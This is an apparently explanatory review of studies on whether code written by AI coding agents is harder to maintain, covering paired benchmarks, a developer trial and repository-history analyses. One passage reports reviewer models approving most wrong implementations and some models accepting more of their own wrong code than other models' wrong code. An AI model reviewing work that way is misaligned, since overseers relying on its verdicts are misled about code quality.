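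When both runs succeeded, the agent used about 3% more tokens on its own code than on human-written code, which is well within the margin of error. The researchers also tested six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, and none predicted whether the change would hinder the next task. The test included only 36 cases of hindrance, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

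### How parse_crontab passed its tests and still broke

The parse_crontab case described at the start shows how code can pass every earlier test and still cause a later failure. Python 3 lacks `xrange`, which counts through a series of numbers. At the top of the module, the developer set `xrange` to Python 3's `range` and defined `_number_types`, a list of the accepted number types.

The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, edited only the `next()` function. It replaced `xrange` with `range` and listed the number types inline.

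The later commits added code that uses `xrange` in `next()` and both names in `test()`. Neither name is defined in the agent's version, so Python stops with an error when it reaches one. The agent therefore failed a task that only required the library to accept `sun` as the end of a range of weekdays.

This pair is presumably one of the 36 in which the agent's code passed all the earlier tests but the follow-on task succeeded only on the developers' code. In 53 pairs, the task succeeded only on the agent's code. Cases like parse_crontab do occur, but in these projects they were not common enough to put the agent's code at a disadvantage on average.

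### Three success rates in BOBA-Bench

BOBA-Bench, by Cuadron and Gupta, follows agents for longer. It has 280 chains from 140 Python projects, and each chain has 20 requests taken from the project's history. Every request opens a new conversation on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests grade the result, but the agent is not told its grade or that it is working on a chain. Ten models attempted each chain eight times.

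The study's main results are three success rates that measure different things:

- Agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. This agrees with a separate result in the study, in which models completed 93% to 97% of requests that started from the developers' code.
- Within the chains, they completed 66% to 84% of requests, depending on the model. A request counts as completed only if the tests still failing from earlier requests pass too. If an agent makes a mistake on request 10 and never repairs it, requests 10 to 20 all count as incomplete. Its score is then 9 out of 20, or 45%, even if it does the last ten jobs perfectly.
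- They completed 51% of whole chains, with a range from 39% to 67%. Here only the final code matters. It must pass every hidden test that still applies after request 20, so a mistake that the agent repairs along the way does no harm.

The 95% may be too high. In an earlier check, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each attempted the requests up to eight times, starting from the developers' code. Together they solved only 78% of the requests in the final benchmark. The check may have understated how many were solvable, because the researchers later rewrote almost a quarter of the instructions. Within chains, models passed the requests left unsolved in the check only 1 to 4 points less often than the others.

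A small failure rate is enough to spoil most long chains. While a chain was still free of mistakes, models failed about 3% to 6% of the requests they reached. If the failure rate per request is h, the chance of completing 20 requests without a mistake is (1 − h)²⁰:

| Failure rate per request | No mistake after 5 requests | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 4.5% | 79% | 63% | 40% |
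| 6% | 73% | 54% | 29% |

The observed share of chains with no mistake or regression ranged from 28% to 56%, and the formula came within 3 points of every model's first-attempt result. The formula does not predict the 51% for whole chains, because that figure also includes chains where the agent made mistakes and later fixed them.

The good fit is relevant to whether code debt builds up, because the failure rate should climb along a chain if agents' code becomes steadily harder to work with. Across the ten models, the rate averaged 3.7% for the first five requests and 5.3% for the last five, with most of the rise coming early. Code debt could explain an increase of that size, but so could the growing number of earlier features that an agent can break.

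### Checked agent code compared with unnoticed mistakes

Cuadron and Gupta also measured the two effects separately. To get sound agent code, they had the agent retry each request until its code passed the hidden tests. They then gave the agent the next request eight times on that code and eight times on the developers' code. Across eleven models, the difference ranged from −3.6 to +0.8 points and averaged about −1.

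The difference was statistically clear for Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 5 completed 94.8% of requests on human code and 91.2% on its own, so its failure rate rose from 5.2% to 8.8%, an increase of more than two-thirds. The disadvantage did not clearly grow between the 4th and the 14th request, but the margins of error after 14 requests are wide. For Claude Fable 5, the interval runs from −7.9 to +1.1 points.

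Selection affects this comparison too. Depending on the model, the researchers obtained no usable verified agent code for 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, so the comparison probably excludes the hardest ones.

To measure the effect of a mistake, they let agents continue after a request that had failed its hidden tests without anyone telling them. For three models, they also ran the same next request from the developers' code. The table shows how often the next request failed its own tests, leaving out any failures it inherited:

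| Model | Failure rate on the developers' code | Failure rate after an unnoticed mistake | Increase in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

An unnoticed mistake added roughly 9 to 19 percentage points to the failure rate, while having an agent rather than a human write checked code added about 1. When the next request left the mistaken code alone, the increase was smaller for Kimi K3 (14.0 points) but larger for Claude Fable 5 (25.8) and GPT-6 Astra (21.4), though with wide margins of error. Increases that large would be odd if the mistake were the only cause. Code with one known mistake may well contain other faults, some of which could be structural, and this complicates the comparison.

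Two other benchmarks give similar results. *FeatureArc* uses larger changes, with a median of 426 lines per stage, in four programming languages. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour 70% of the time after a successful stage and 23% of the time after a failed one. Comparing agents on the same stage of the same task narrows the gap only slightly, to 73% and 29%, though weaker agents are also more likely to have failed the earlier stage. When agents had passed every earlier stage, their success rate stayed between 67% and 78%, with no downward trend. The benchmark has no runs on human-written code, so it cannot show whether agents would have done better building on that.

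*ChainSWE* (2026) looked at bugs that an agent could fix from a perfect starting state but not after its own earlier fixes. In the failures that the researchers could trace to a single shared file, the agent had more often left out something the later fix needed than changed too much. Such an omission may be an untested error or, as with parse_crontab, a narrow fix that causes trouble only later.

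### Why agents do not notice, and what one message changes

In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. But submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, barely below the 8.6% rate for all submissions. Agents tend to test what they wrote, which does not always match the request. They also seldom discover the mistake later. In *FeatureArc*, agents overlooked the earlier error in 95% of the stages that followed a failure.

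A second agent could review the work, but the 53% accuracy mentioned earlier is barely better than guessing. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, so guessing would average 50%. Most models approved nearly everything, even though they could write and run their own tests, and seven of the ten accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 42% to 58% of the correct ones. They also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code.

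The researchers then began telling the agent when a request had failed verification, and allowed it one repair attempt each time. The average completion rate for whole chains rose from 51% to 59%, with individual models gaining 1 to 22 points. The failure message contained no advice about structure, so the improvement almost certainly came from correcting errors.

The repairs raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points, as agents sometimes broke working code while looking for a fault they could not see. A single message naming the failing tests achieved about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points.

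Users have no hidden tests, but they can often try a new feature before asking for the next one. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as it did on correct code. This result may somewhat overstate the benefit of repair, since the mistakes that agents repaired were probably the milder ones.

### Do the three studies disagree?

In CodeThread, agents did 5.5 points worse on agent code that had passed the available tests than on human-written code. The loss on checked agent code was about 1 point in BOBA-Bench, and SWE-Maintain found no clear loss. The studies may differ mainly in how much their tests checked.

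CodeThread relies on each benchmark's existing tests to confirm that the agent restored the old behaviour. Cuadron and Gupta found a median of 50 such tests per task in SWE-bench Verified, where nearly every task has some. Only 49% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks have any. For the rest, CodeThread could discard code that had already solved the later task, but it could not test whether the restored functions still worked.

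SWE-Bench Pro supplied 259 of the 406 tasks in the main comparison. The average loss was 6.8 points on those tasks and 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Untested errors would produce this pattern, but SWE-Bench Pro's changes are also longer and involve more files, which could explain the difference equally well.

Tests can also favour human code unfairly. They come from the project's own history, and some depend on a detail of the developers' earlier work that no instruction mentions. Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 chains for this reason, after models failed a hidden test when building on their own code but passed it when building on the developers' code. CodeThread has no such step, so its gap may be too large. But code debt would produce the same result, so removing those chains may have made BOBA-Bench's gap slightly too small.

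The difference may also come from the models. CodeThread tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are several generations older than most of the models in BOBA-Bench, and newer models may write code that is easier to build on. Adding tests of input checks and error handling to CodeThread's first step, then repeating the comparison on the code that passes them, would settle the matter. If the gap closed, errors that the original tests missed would have caused it.

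For now, inherited failures explain most of the loss that these experiments measured. Their effect is large and appears in every study that sorted later tasks by earlier results. The evidence for code debt is weaker, consisting of a difference of a few points for some models, individual cases like parse_crontab, and the unexplained part of CodeThread's gap.

### Large systems, long histories and human successors

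Poor structure had little opportunity to do harm in these experiments. The median SWE-Maintain project has 1,744 lines of code, and the median change is 17 lines. BOBA-Bench's projects are smaller still, with a median of 424 lines before their first chain. An agent can read a whole program of that size, so how the code is organized hardly matters. Messy code increased token use most clearly in the earlier experiment with a file of more than 17,000 lines. CodeThread used large projects, but the agent rewrote only three or four functions on average, and people had written everything else in both versions.

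The histories are short too. SWE-Maintain's episodes have three tasks, and 55 of the 200 later tasks did not depend on the earlier ones. BOBA-Bench's chains have 20 requests, but in a typical chain, the longest sequence of requests that each used functions or modules introduced by an earlier one had only about six links. In SlopCodeBench, the structure of agents' code kept getting worse over as many as eight checkpoints. If that decline starts to cause failures only after fifty or a hundred changes, none of these studies could have detected those failures.

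In all three comparisons, the agent that worked on agent-written code was continuing its own work. It may find its own coding habits easier to follow than another model would, and a person might find them harder to follow than either model.

None of the three studies had people make the later change. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) comes closer. In it, 54 computer science students built a website, some with an agent that edited the code for them and others with a chatbot that left the writing to them. When they extended their websites without an agent, both groups did about equally well, although the agent users understood their code less. The researchers think two effects cancelled out, because the agent's code was better to begin with but harder for the students to use. The students were extending programs they had just built, which is easier than extending a stranger's code.

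## A randomised trial of developers changing AI-assisted code

Someone other than the original author often makes the next change to a program. Even when an agent wrote the code, a human still usually makes that change. In the repositories examined in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), people made 88.6% of the later modifications to agent code written under human supervision.

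Borg and colleagues ran the *Echoes of AI* experiment from October 2024 to January 2025. One group of developers added a feature to a program, with or without AI, and a second group then built on their work. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods in advance.

### Two filters for a recipe website

Participants played consultants hired by a fictional company to improve its recipe website. The site was a Java application of about 2,000 lines in 47 files. Senior developers had built it with deliberately mediocre code, incomplete tests and a planted bug.

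In phase 1, participants added a filter for the total time a recipe takes. They produced 39 valid solutions with AI and 37 without. In phase 2, each new participant took over one of these solutions and added a filter for cost per serving, without using AI. Both filters require changes to the same search function, so the second developer had to work with the first developer's code.

Phase 2 randomly assigned developers to AI-assisted or unassisted code, so differences in skill, patience and working conditions should roughly balance out between the two groups. Phase 1 solutions had to pass three acceptance tests before anyone could inherit them. This makes the comparison closer to a test of code debt than of inherited failures, though some errors may have slipped past so few tests.

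The weak point is phase 1, where the researchers did not assign AI at random. They gave it to people who already liked working with it, partly because people told to abandon their usual methods might break the rules. The AI group included more Java beginners and fewer advanced Java developers. If the two kinds of code differ, the reason could be the developers who wrote them and not the AI. One analysis adjusts for Java skill and AI habits, but it can't adjust for everything else that separates people who like AI from people who don't.

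The same caution applies to the time saved in phase 1, where the median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI. The most common AI tools were GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor.

### Results for the second developers

The researchers measured four things in phase 2:

- Completion time, from receiving the code to submitting the finished change.
- CodeHealth, the 1-to-10 structural score described earlier, averaged over the whole project with longer files counting for more.
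- Test coverage, the share of lines that the project's tests run.
- Perceived productivity, the average of ten ratings from 1 to 5 on statements about focus, progress and enjoyment.

Forty people finished the task on AI-assisted code and 35 on unassisted code. None of the differences between them was statistically significant:

| Measure | AI-assisted code | Unassisted code | Difference (95% interval) | p-value |
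|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) | 0.56 |
| Mean CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) | 0.49 |
| Mean perceived productivity | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.1 (−0.4 to +0.1) | 0.37 |

A second, Bayesian analysis started from an assumption about the likely effect and updated it with the data. It estimated that the second developer took 12.6% less time when the first developer was a habitual AI user, with a 95% interval from about 46% less to 33% more. The probability of any time saving was 76%, but it fell below 40% when the analysis started from a pessimistic assumption, so the data do not settle whether there was a saving.

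The one clearer result was that the finished project scored 0.10 higher on CodeHealth (interval 0.02 to 0.19) if a habitual AI user had written the first feature with AI. This held whichever assumption the analysis started from. The difference was larger for Java skill, with projects scoring 0.16 higher if the first author was an advanced Java developer rather than a beginner.

A gain of 0.10 probably doesn't mean much for the next maintainer. Longer files count for more in the average, so an author can raise it by adding a lot of clean new code without changing the old code. One participant with AI added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a styling library, to the 2,000-line application and got the second-highest CodeHealth score in phase 1. The person who inherited that solution also ended with one of the highest scores in phase 2, but spent 5.5 hours on the task. Borg and colleagues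 describe this person as ambitious, so the extra code may not be why the task took that long. They still warn that AI could bloat codebases even if each file is easy to read.

### A third condition in the search function

The original search function checked whether the user had entered a search term. Phase 1 added a time limit, and phase 2 added a cost limit. A quick way to handle the cost limit is to add it to an existing condition, so that one long line checks all three filters. Another way is to give each filter its own branch or function.

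Developers who inherited AI-assisted code introduced an overly complicated condition in 18% of their solutions, compared with 3% of solutions built on unassisted code. They also made an already complex function more complex in 55% of solutions, compared with 31%. But they removed that kind of complexity more often, in 20% of solutions compared with 9%.

Unassisted code had a different weakness. Developers working without AI tended to split the work into small functions, so the developers who later changed their code had to pass more separate numbers and pieces of text between functions. CodeScene's tool flagged this in 26% of unassisted solutions, compared with 8% of AI-assisted ones. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the researchers compared several kinds of fault in only 75 solutions. They still help explain how two sets of code can have nearly the same average score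 but different problems. Nobody added a fourth filter, so it is unknown which problems would have made that change harder.

### How large an effect the trial could miss

The null result is only limited reassurance, because the trial had too few participants to detect a small or medium-sized effect reliably. The researchers had wanted 128 people in phase 2, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75 people, the chance was about 57%, and for a small effect it was 17%. The interval for completion time includes a slowdown of 38 minutes, or 22%, which is large enough to matter to a software team.

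Much of the recorded time also had little to do with the inherited code. Many participants were new to this kind of Java application or struggled to get it running. One person in phase 2 reported spending 1.5 hours on the task but probably less than five minutes on the code changes. Suppose 100 of the typical 136 minutes went on setup and background reading. If badly structured code made the remaining 36 minutes of work 50% slower, the total would rise by only 18 minutes, which would be unlikely to show up in the trial's results.

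The recorded times were also unreliable because nearly half of all participants took breaks. For those participants, the researchers mostly used self-estimated times instead. Some participants started from the same solution, so the 75 results came from only 51 starting solutions. The tests treat the results as independent, which probably makes the intervals a little too narrow.

Two-thirds of the people assigned to phase 2 never submitted a valid solution. If bad code drove some of them away, the completion times would not show it. These dropouts probably did not distort the comparison much, because the researchers invited about three people for each phase 1 solution, and roughly a third of each group finished.

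The results also come from a narrow setting. The application was small enough to read in an afternoon, and each successor made one change. The successors worked without AI, which is now unusual. Most importantly, no participant handed the whole first task to an autonomous agent. One developer with 30 years' experience described constantly reminding the AI to follow current best practice, because it sometimes gave "hacky answers". Code that an agent writes without such supervision could be worse, or it could be better because the models of 2026 are much stronger.

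Some of the researchers also have commercial interests. Borg works for CodeScene, and three others work for a consultancy that offers AI-accelerated software delivery. The researchers published their plan beforehand and released the data afterwards, which limits how far those interests could have shaped the results.

### What people understand of code they delegated

No published experiment appears to have repeated this handover with code from an autonomous agent. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), an early controlled study of developers working with agents, found that agents reduced the effort of finishing tasks. It listed users' understanding of what agents do as an unsolved problem. Later experiments have measured that understanding in the person who delegated the work, not in a developer who takes over the code.

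Borg and colleagues use the term cognitive debt for mental effort that people skip now, which causes them difficulty later. Their trial could not detect it in the first developers, because different developers, with no earlier understanding of the code, made the second change.

The student experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* comes closest to measuring it with an agent. The researchers assigned its two tools at random, an agent running GPT-4.1 and a chatbot limited to short, generic snippets. After building their website, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, the students answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets that the questions quoted:

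| Question about the student's own code | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

When asked to recognise their own code, agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. But they predicted the effect of a change as well as the other participants did, and of the four tests, this one is the closest to maintenance work. The researchers suspect that the prediction questions were too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved.

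The students then had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way to win, and this time they all used the limited chatbot. Students who had used the agent earlier scored about 4 percentage points higher, with an interval from −16 to +24. A statistical breakdown links the agent to a gain of 18 points through more accurate first versions and a loss of 20 points through weaker understanding. The trial randomised access to the agent but not understanding of the code, so the breakdown is suggestive at best.

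The gain of 18 points is also weak evidence about the code's structure. The researchers measured the quality of the first version by how many requirements it met, and some faults in it lowered later scores. For example, a student whose game never placed symbols properly could not earn the points for colouring them without fixing that first. So at least part of the agent's advantage was that its users started the later work with fewer errors in their own code.

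How people used the agent may also matter. Those who approved its edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let edits through by sending the next prompt. These groups had only seven and six people, and the first group already knew more about web development.

Professional developers show a similar loss when they learn something new with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers complete two short tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half the developers had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. They were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz taken afterwards without AI. The paper sorts these 26 developers into six patterns of AI use. Average scores ranged from 24% to 39% for the patterns that relied on the assistant to write or debug code, and from 65% to 86%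 for those that involved asking it for explanations or concepts. These averages are rough because each pattern included only a few people. The quiz covered the library and not the developers' own programs, but someone who does not know a library will also find it harder to maintain code that uses it.

The loss may be greatest for knowledge that the code does not record. RDEL's newsletter article *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* summarises an experiment in which developers answered questions about code they had written with or without AI. AI users did significantly worse on open questions, such as why they had implemented something a certain way, but not on closed ones about where the code did something. A new maintainer can search the code to find where something happens, but often has to ask the author why it was written that way.

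People who write code with AI may also feel less responsible for it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT regarded 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% for students who worked without AI.

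## What repository histories show about AI-written code

Experiments can hold the task and the tests constant, but most follow small programs for a short time. Public repositories contain large projects and months of later changes that developers made for their own reasons. However, developers also chose where to use AI, so a difference between AI-written and human-written code may only reflect those choices.

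### Finding AI-written code and tracking what happens to it

Most studies rely on labels to identify AI-written code. AIDev, a public dataset, contains more than 456,000 pull requests that five coding agents made between December 2024 and July 2025. It identifies them by signs such as the branch name, the account that opened the pull request or a line naming the agent as co-author. Claude Code adds such a line to its commits by default, which helped *Agentic Much?* (2026) identify 90,321 Claude Code commits. OpenAI's Codex does not sign its commits, so some studies leave it out. Other researchers search for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" or train a classifier to detect AI-written code.

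The labels are imperfect. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* describes a check of 325 merged pull requests labelled as agents' work. An agent had made the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, an agent and a person together in 21.8%, and a person in 6.2%. Errors in the human group are harder to measure, because a developer who pastes in code from a chatbot usually leaves no trace. Hidden AI use in that group would tend to make any real difference between the groups look smaller.

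Researchers then count later changes to the code. The simplest to count is an edit, when a commit changes or deletes a line. Survival studies measure how long lines last before they are edited, and account for lines still unchanged when the study ends. Churn studies measure how much new code people rewrite soon after it is added. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are rarer but more clearly a sign of trouble.

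Bug fixes are harder to count, because researchers have to work out why someone made a commit and which earlier change caused the problem. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) uses a rough method that checks whether the previous commit to the same file came from an AI, although that commit may have changed different lines. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) runs code checkers before and after each AI commit in more than 6,000 repositories, then checks whether new warnings remain in the latest version. A warning that remains for months may be a lasting problem, or it may be too minor for anyone to fix.

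### Fewer changes to files that agents created

If AI-written code were unusually hard to maintain, people might have to keep changing it. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* by following 508 agent-created files and 508 human-created files for at least six months each. Both sets of files came from the same 100 repositories in AIDev and were created during the same period.

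The AI-generated files had 1,543 later commits, about 3.0 per file, and the human-written files had 1,695, about 3.3 per file. The gap was widest in the first month, when AI-generated files had about half as many commits as human-written ones, and it narrowed from the fourth month. Changes to AI-generated files also affected a smaller share of each file.

| Type of later commit | AI-generated files | Human files |
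|---|---|---|
| New features | 336 | 256 |
| Bug fixes | 181 | 284 |
| Restructuring | 219 | 256 |
| Documentation only | 166 | 275 |
| All types, including others | 1,543 | 1,695 |

The AI-generated files may have needed less work. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may also avoid code they find hard to understand, or that some of the files may hardly be used. Age is a less likely explanation because both groups of files date from the same period, but it matters in studies that compare recent AI-written code with older human code.

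The two groups may also contain different kinds of files, since the researchers matched them by repository and period but not by purpose. The human files had 109 more documentation-only commits, which suggests that more of those files were documentation. Without those commits, the AI-generated files had 3% fewer changes than the human ones, instead of 9%.

The extra feature commits are ambiguous too. Sawada and colleagues suggest that the agents' first versions did not cover everything the project needed, but the agents may just as well have worked on parts of the project that were still growing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give both kinds of code the same next task, as in the paired experiments described earlier.

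*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* applied a similar design to other AIDev data and found that the result depended on the agent. Files from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, had 0.102 later commits a month, compared with 0.140 for human-written files. Files from Devin, which works more independently, had 0.156.

### How long AI-written lines last

Several studies follow individual lines or pull requests instead of whole files. Many of them report a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which AI-written lines change at any given moment divided by the rate for human-written lines. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 0.8 means AI-written lines change at a 20% lower rate.

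*Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study by the team behind the re-analysis, tested whether agents write "disposable" code that people soon replace. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed every line added to 182 repositories over about a year. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counted follow-up commits and reverts after 26,283 merged pull requests. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) measured how soon people changed new files or removed new functions and classes.

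| Study | Comparison group | Result for AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| *Will It Survive?* | Human lines in the same repositories | Hazard ratio 0.83 overall, 0.76 for supervised agents and 0.95 for Devin |
| Xia and Miller | Human lines in the same repositories | Hazard ratio 1.11 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45) |
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | Human pull requests in the same repositories | Follow-up commits relative to size: median 0.5 for Claude Code, 5.3 for humans; Codex and Devin similar to humans |
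| *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* | Human pull requests | Median time to change a new file 0.88 days, against 23; to remove a new function or class 3 days, against 34 |

Claude Code's churn is low partly because *Not All Agents Are Equal* divides it by the number of changed lines, which favours an agent that submits larger changes even if people return to its work just as often. Before this adjustment, Claude Code's pull requests had only negligibly fewer follow-up commits than human ones. Revert rates avoid this problem, and they vary by agent. Projects reverted Codex's pull requests at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times it, while the rates for the other three agents did not differ clearly from the human rate.

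The very short times in the last row cover only files and functions that somebody later changed or removed. Quick edits may also mean only that an agent delivers its work in instalments. Devin typically changed its own code 2.8 days after the merge, and 14 of 20 sampled changes continued the original task or the series it belonged to. Copilot typically changed its own code after 42 days.

The choice of method can reverse a result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* ran 88 versions of the survival analysis, 44 for supervised agents and 44 for Devin, on 854,139 lines from 215 repositories. Code from supervised agents lasted longer than human code in 24 versions, showed no clear difference in 19, and changed sooner in one. For Devin, the counts were 1, 40 and 3.

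One pull request to the pdfme project contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and people later changed only 4.8% of those. If every line counts equally, Devin's hazard ratio across all the repositories is 0.90, so its code seems to last longer than human code. The ratio is 1.19 if every pull request counts equally, and 1.42 if every line counts equally but the pdfme pull request is left out.

Lines in the same project also tend to change together, for example when someone replaces a whole module. Treating 644,177 lines as independent made the margins of error about 50 times too narrow. With that mistake, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed Devin's code changing sooner. After the researchers corrected it, only 3 did, about as many as chance would produce.

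Repository histories offer little support for the idea that projects quickly throw away AI-written code. The result for supervised agents comes mainly from Copilot, and there is too little evidence on Devin to conclude much. Only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, so a comparison within them could detect only differences larger than about threefold.

### Bug fixes and the trouble with labelling them

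Why people edit code matters more than how often they edit it. Xia and Miller found no clear difference in the overall rate of change, but agent-written lines had corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) at a 49% higher rate than human-written lines in the same projects (interval 5% to 112%). Most of the difference came from bug fixes. The absolute difference was small, with bug fixes changing 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones after 180 days.

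Agents' commits also introduced 14% more security warnings per line of source code, and the increase for serious warnings was 51%. These warnings come from a checker that looks for known patterns, so some will be false alarms. But unlike the number of later bug fixes, the number of warnings does not depend on how often people return to the code.

The bug-fix result is less certain because it depends on how the researchers classify commits. One commit restyled 128 lines of Devin's code, but its message began with "fix:". Keyword rules classify it as a bug fix, while two of the three language models in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* classified it as a general improvement. A person labelled 618 commits, and agreement with those labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect), was 0.38 for the keyword rules and about 0.70 for the models.

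When the same researchers repeated Xia and Miller's comparison on their own data, agent-written code had a 32% lower rate of corrective changes than human code with keyword-first labels, and a 37% higher rate with labels from language models. Neither difference was statistically significant. Xia and Miller used more careful rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with a person's on 100 commits. Their result may well be right for their projects, but the other data do not confirm it.

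Even a well-labelled bug fix does not show whether the original code was wrong. In the tax example, the refund formula `price * 1.20` was correct until the rate began to vary by region. If somebody forgot to update it then and fixed it later, the history would show a bug fix to the original author's line, although the problem was that the code repeated the tax rate in nine places. Counts of bug fixes therefore mix errors present at delivery with the effects of code debt.

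*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) collects practitioners' opinions. The risks they raised include generated code that overlooks the project's requirements (23 mentions), code that is incorrect or made up (20), and relying on AI so much that developers' own knowledge suffers (16). These counts show what practitioners worry about, not how often the problems occur.

Xia and Miller also found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. Their model controlled for the number of commits but apparently not for the calendar month, so the two measures could appear linked just because both rose during the year.

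Projects that merged more code without review also edited agent-written lines more often relative to human-written lines. Each extra 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests went with a ratio of the two edit rates about 6% higher. The ratio covers all edits, not just bug fixes, and the six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of its variation between projects. Xia and Miller write that weaker testing also went with a higher ratio, but in their estimate the ratio was higher in projects that changed more test files, though not significantly so.

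### Code that developers marked as AI-generated

Labels on pull requests miss code that a developer copied from a chatbot. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found some of it by searching for comments that credit tools such as ChatGPT. They identified the function or file each comment referred to and checked samples by hand. For comparison, they matched the AI code with human code of similar length from the same project and language, written before the project's first known use of AI. The matched set includes 36,855 AI-generated functions and other small pieces of code, plus 7,471 whole files.

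Across 77 measures, most structural differences between AI-generated and human code were very small. AI-generated code had more comments and much less duplication (14.3% of lines, compared with 27.6% for human code). The human group was about twice as large, which gave each piece of code more chances to match another, but the pattern remained when the researchers used one human sample for each AI sample. A code checker also raised fewer warnings about the AI-generated code, 10.0 per thousand lines compared with 13.6, although serious warnings were about equally common.

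AI-involved code differed little from other code in the first week, but over 30 and 90 days it had more edits by more people. It also took longer to settle and was slightly more likely to need a fix. Most of the extra work came from a small number of commits that people returned to repeatedly.

The AI-generated code had more follow-up work despite similar structural scores. Untested errors or structural problems that the metrics miss could explain the difference. Another possible reason is that Mao and colleagues took the human code from stable periods, when a project was no longer growing or shrinking quickly, but did not require the same of the AI-generated code. People make fewer follow-up edits in such periods. Developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may also be unusual, perhaps because they are less sure of the code and expect to return to it.

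### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

Another approach is to follow whole projects, which avoids labeling each line. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. It compared these projects with 1,380 that had not adopted Cursor but were similar in age, activity and programming language.

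The study compares each adopter's change over time with the change expected without Cursor. Suppose an adopter's complexity score rises from 1,000 to 1,500, while similar projects go from 1,000 to 1,100. The method attributes to Cursor only the difference between 1,500 and 1,100, an increase of 36%. The average effects were:

| Measure | Change after adopting Cursor | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
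| Commits per month | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| Code-checker warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain in speed was gone after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. Both are totals for the whole project and normally grow with it, but the analysis adjusts for the number of lines.

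He and colleagues then tested whether the extra complexity slowed later work. Projects with more warnings and complexity added fewer lines the following month, and they conclude that accumulated debt was a major cause of the slowdown. This is the most direct evidence of code debt from real projects, but lines added is a poor measure of progress. A team that has just built a large feature will often write less the next month, and a team that is cleaning up its code may add few lines.

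Projects may also adopt Cursor just as they begin a period of heavy work. Adopters and non-adopters followed similar trends before adoption, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Half the adopters had three or fewer contributors, so the results may not apply to large teams. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools.

More complex functions don't necessarily mean worse organisation overall. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) reports no change in the number of architectural smells in Java projects after the projects started using agents. These smells are signs of problems in how a system's larger parts fit together, such as two modules that depend on each other.

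### GitClear's figures

GitClear, which sells software for analysing developers' work, has published some of the best-known figures on AI and code quality. Its earlier reports described a rise in churn, the amount of new code that people revise within two weeks. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, covered a newer analysis of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 by GitClear and GitKraken, which makes tools for managing code. The two companies found that AI assisted about a quarter of all commits and that restructuring of old code had fallen by 74% since 2023.

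Figures like these can show that the mix of work has changed across a very large body of code, but not that AI caused the change, because projects, customers and working habits also changed during those years. A fall in restructuring could mean teams neglect old code, or that they now start more new projects. GitClear also benefits when managers worry about code quality.

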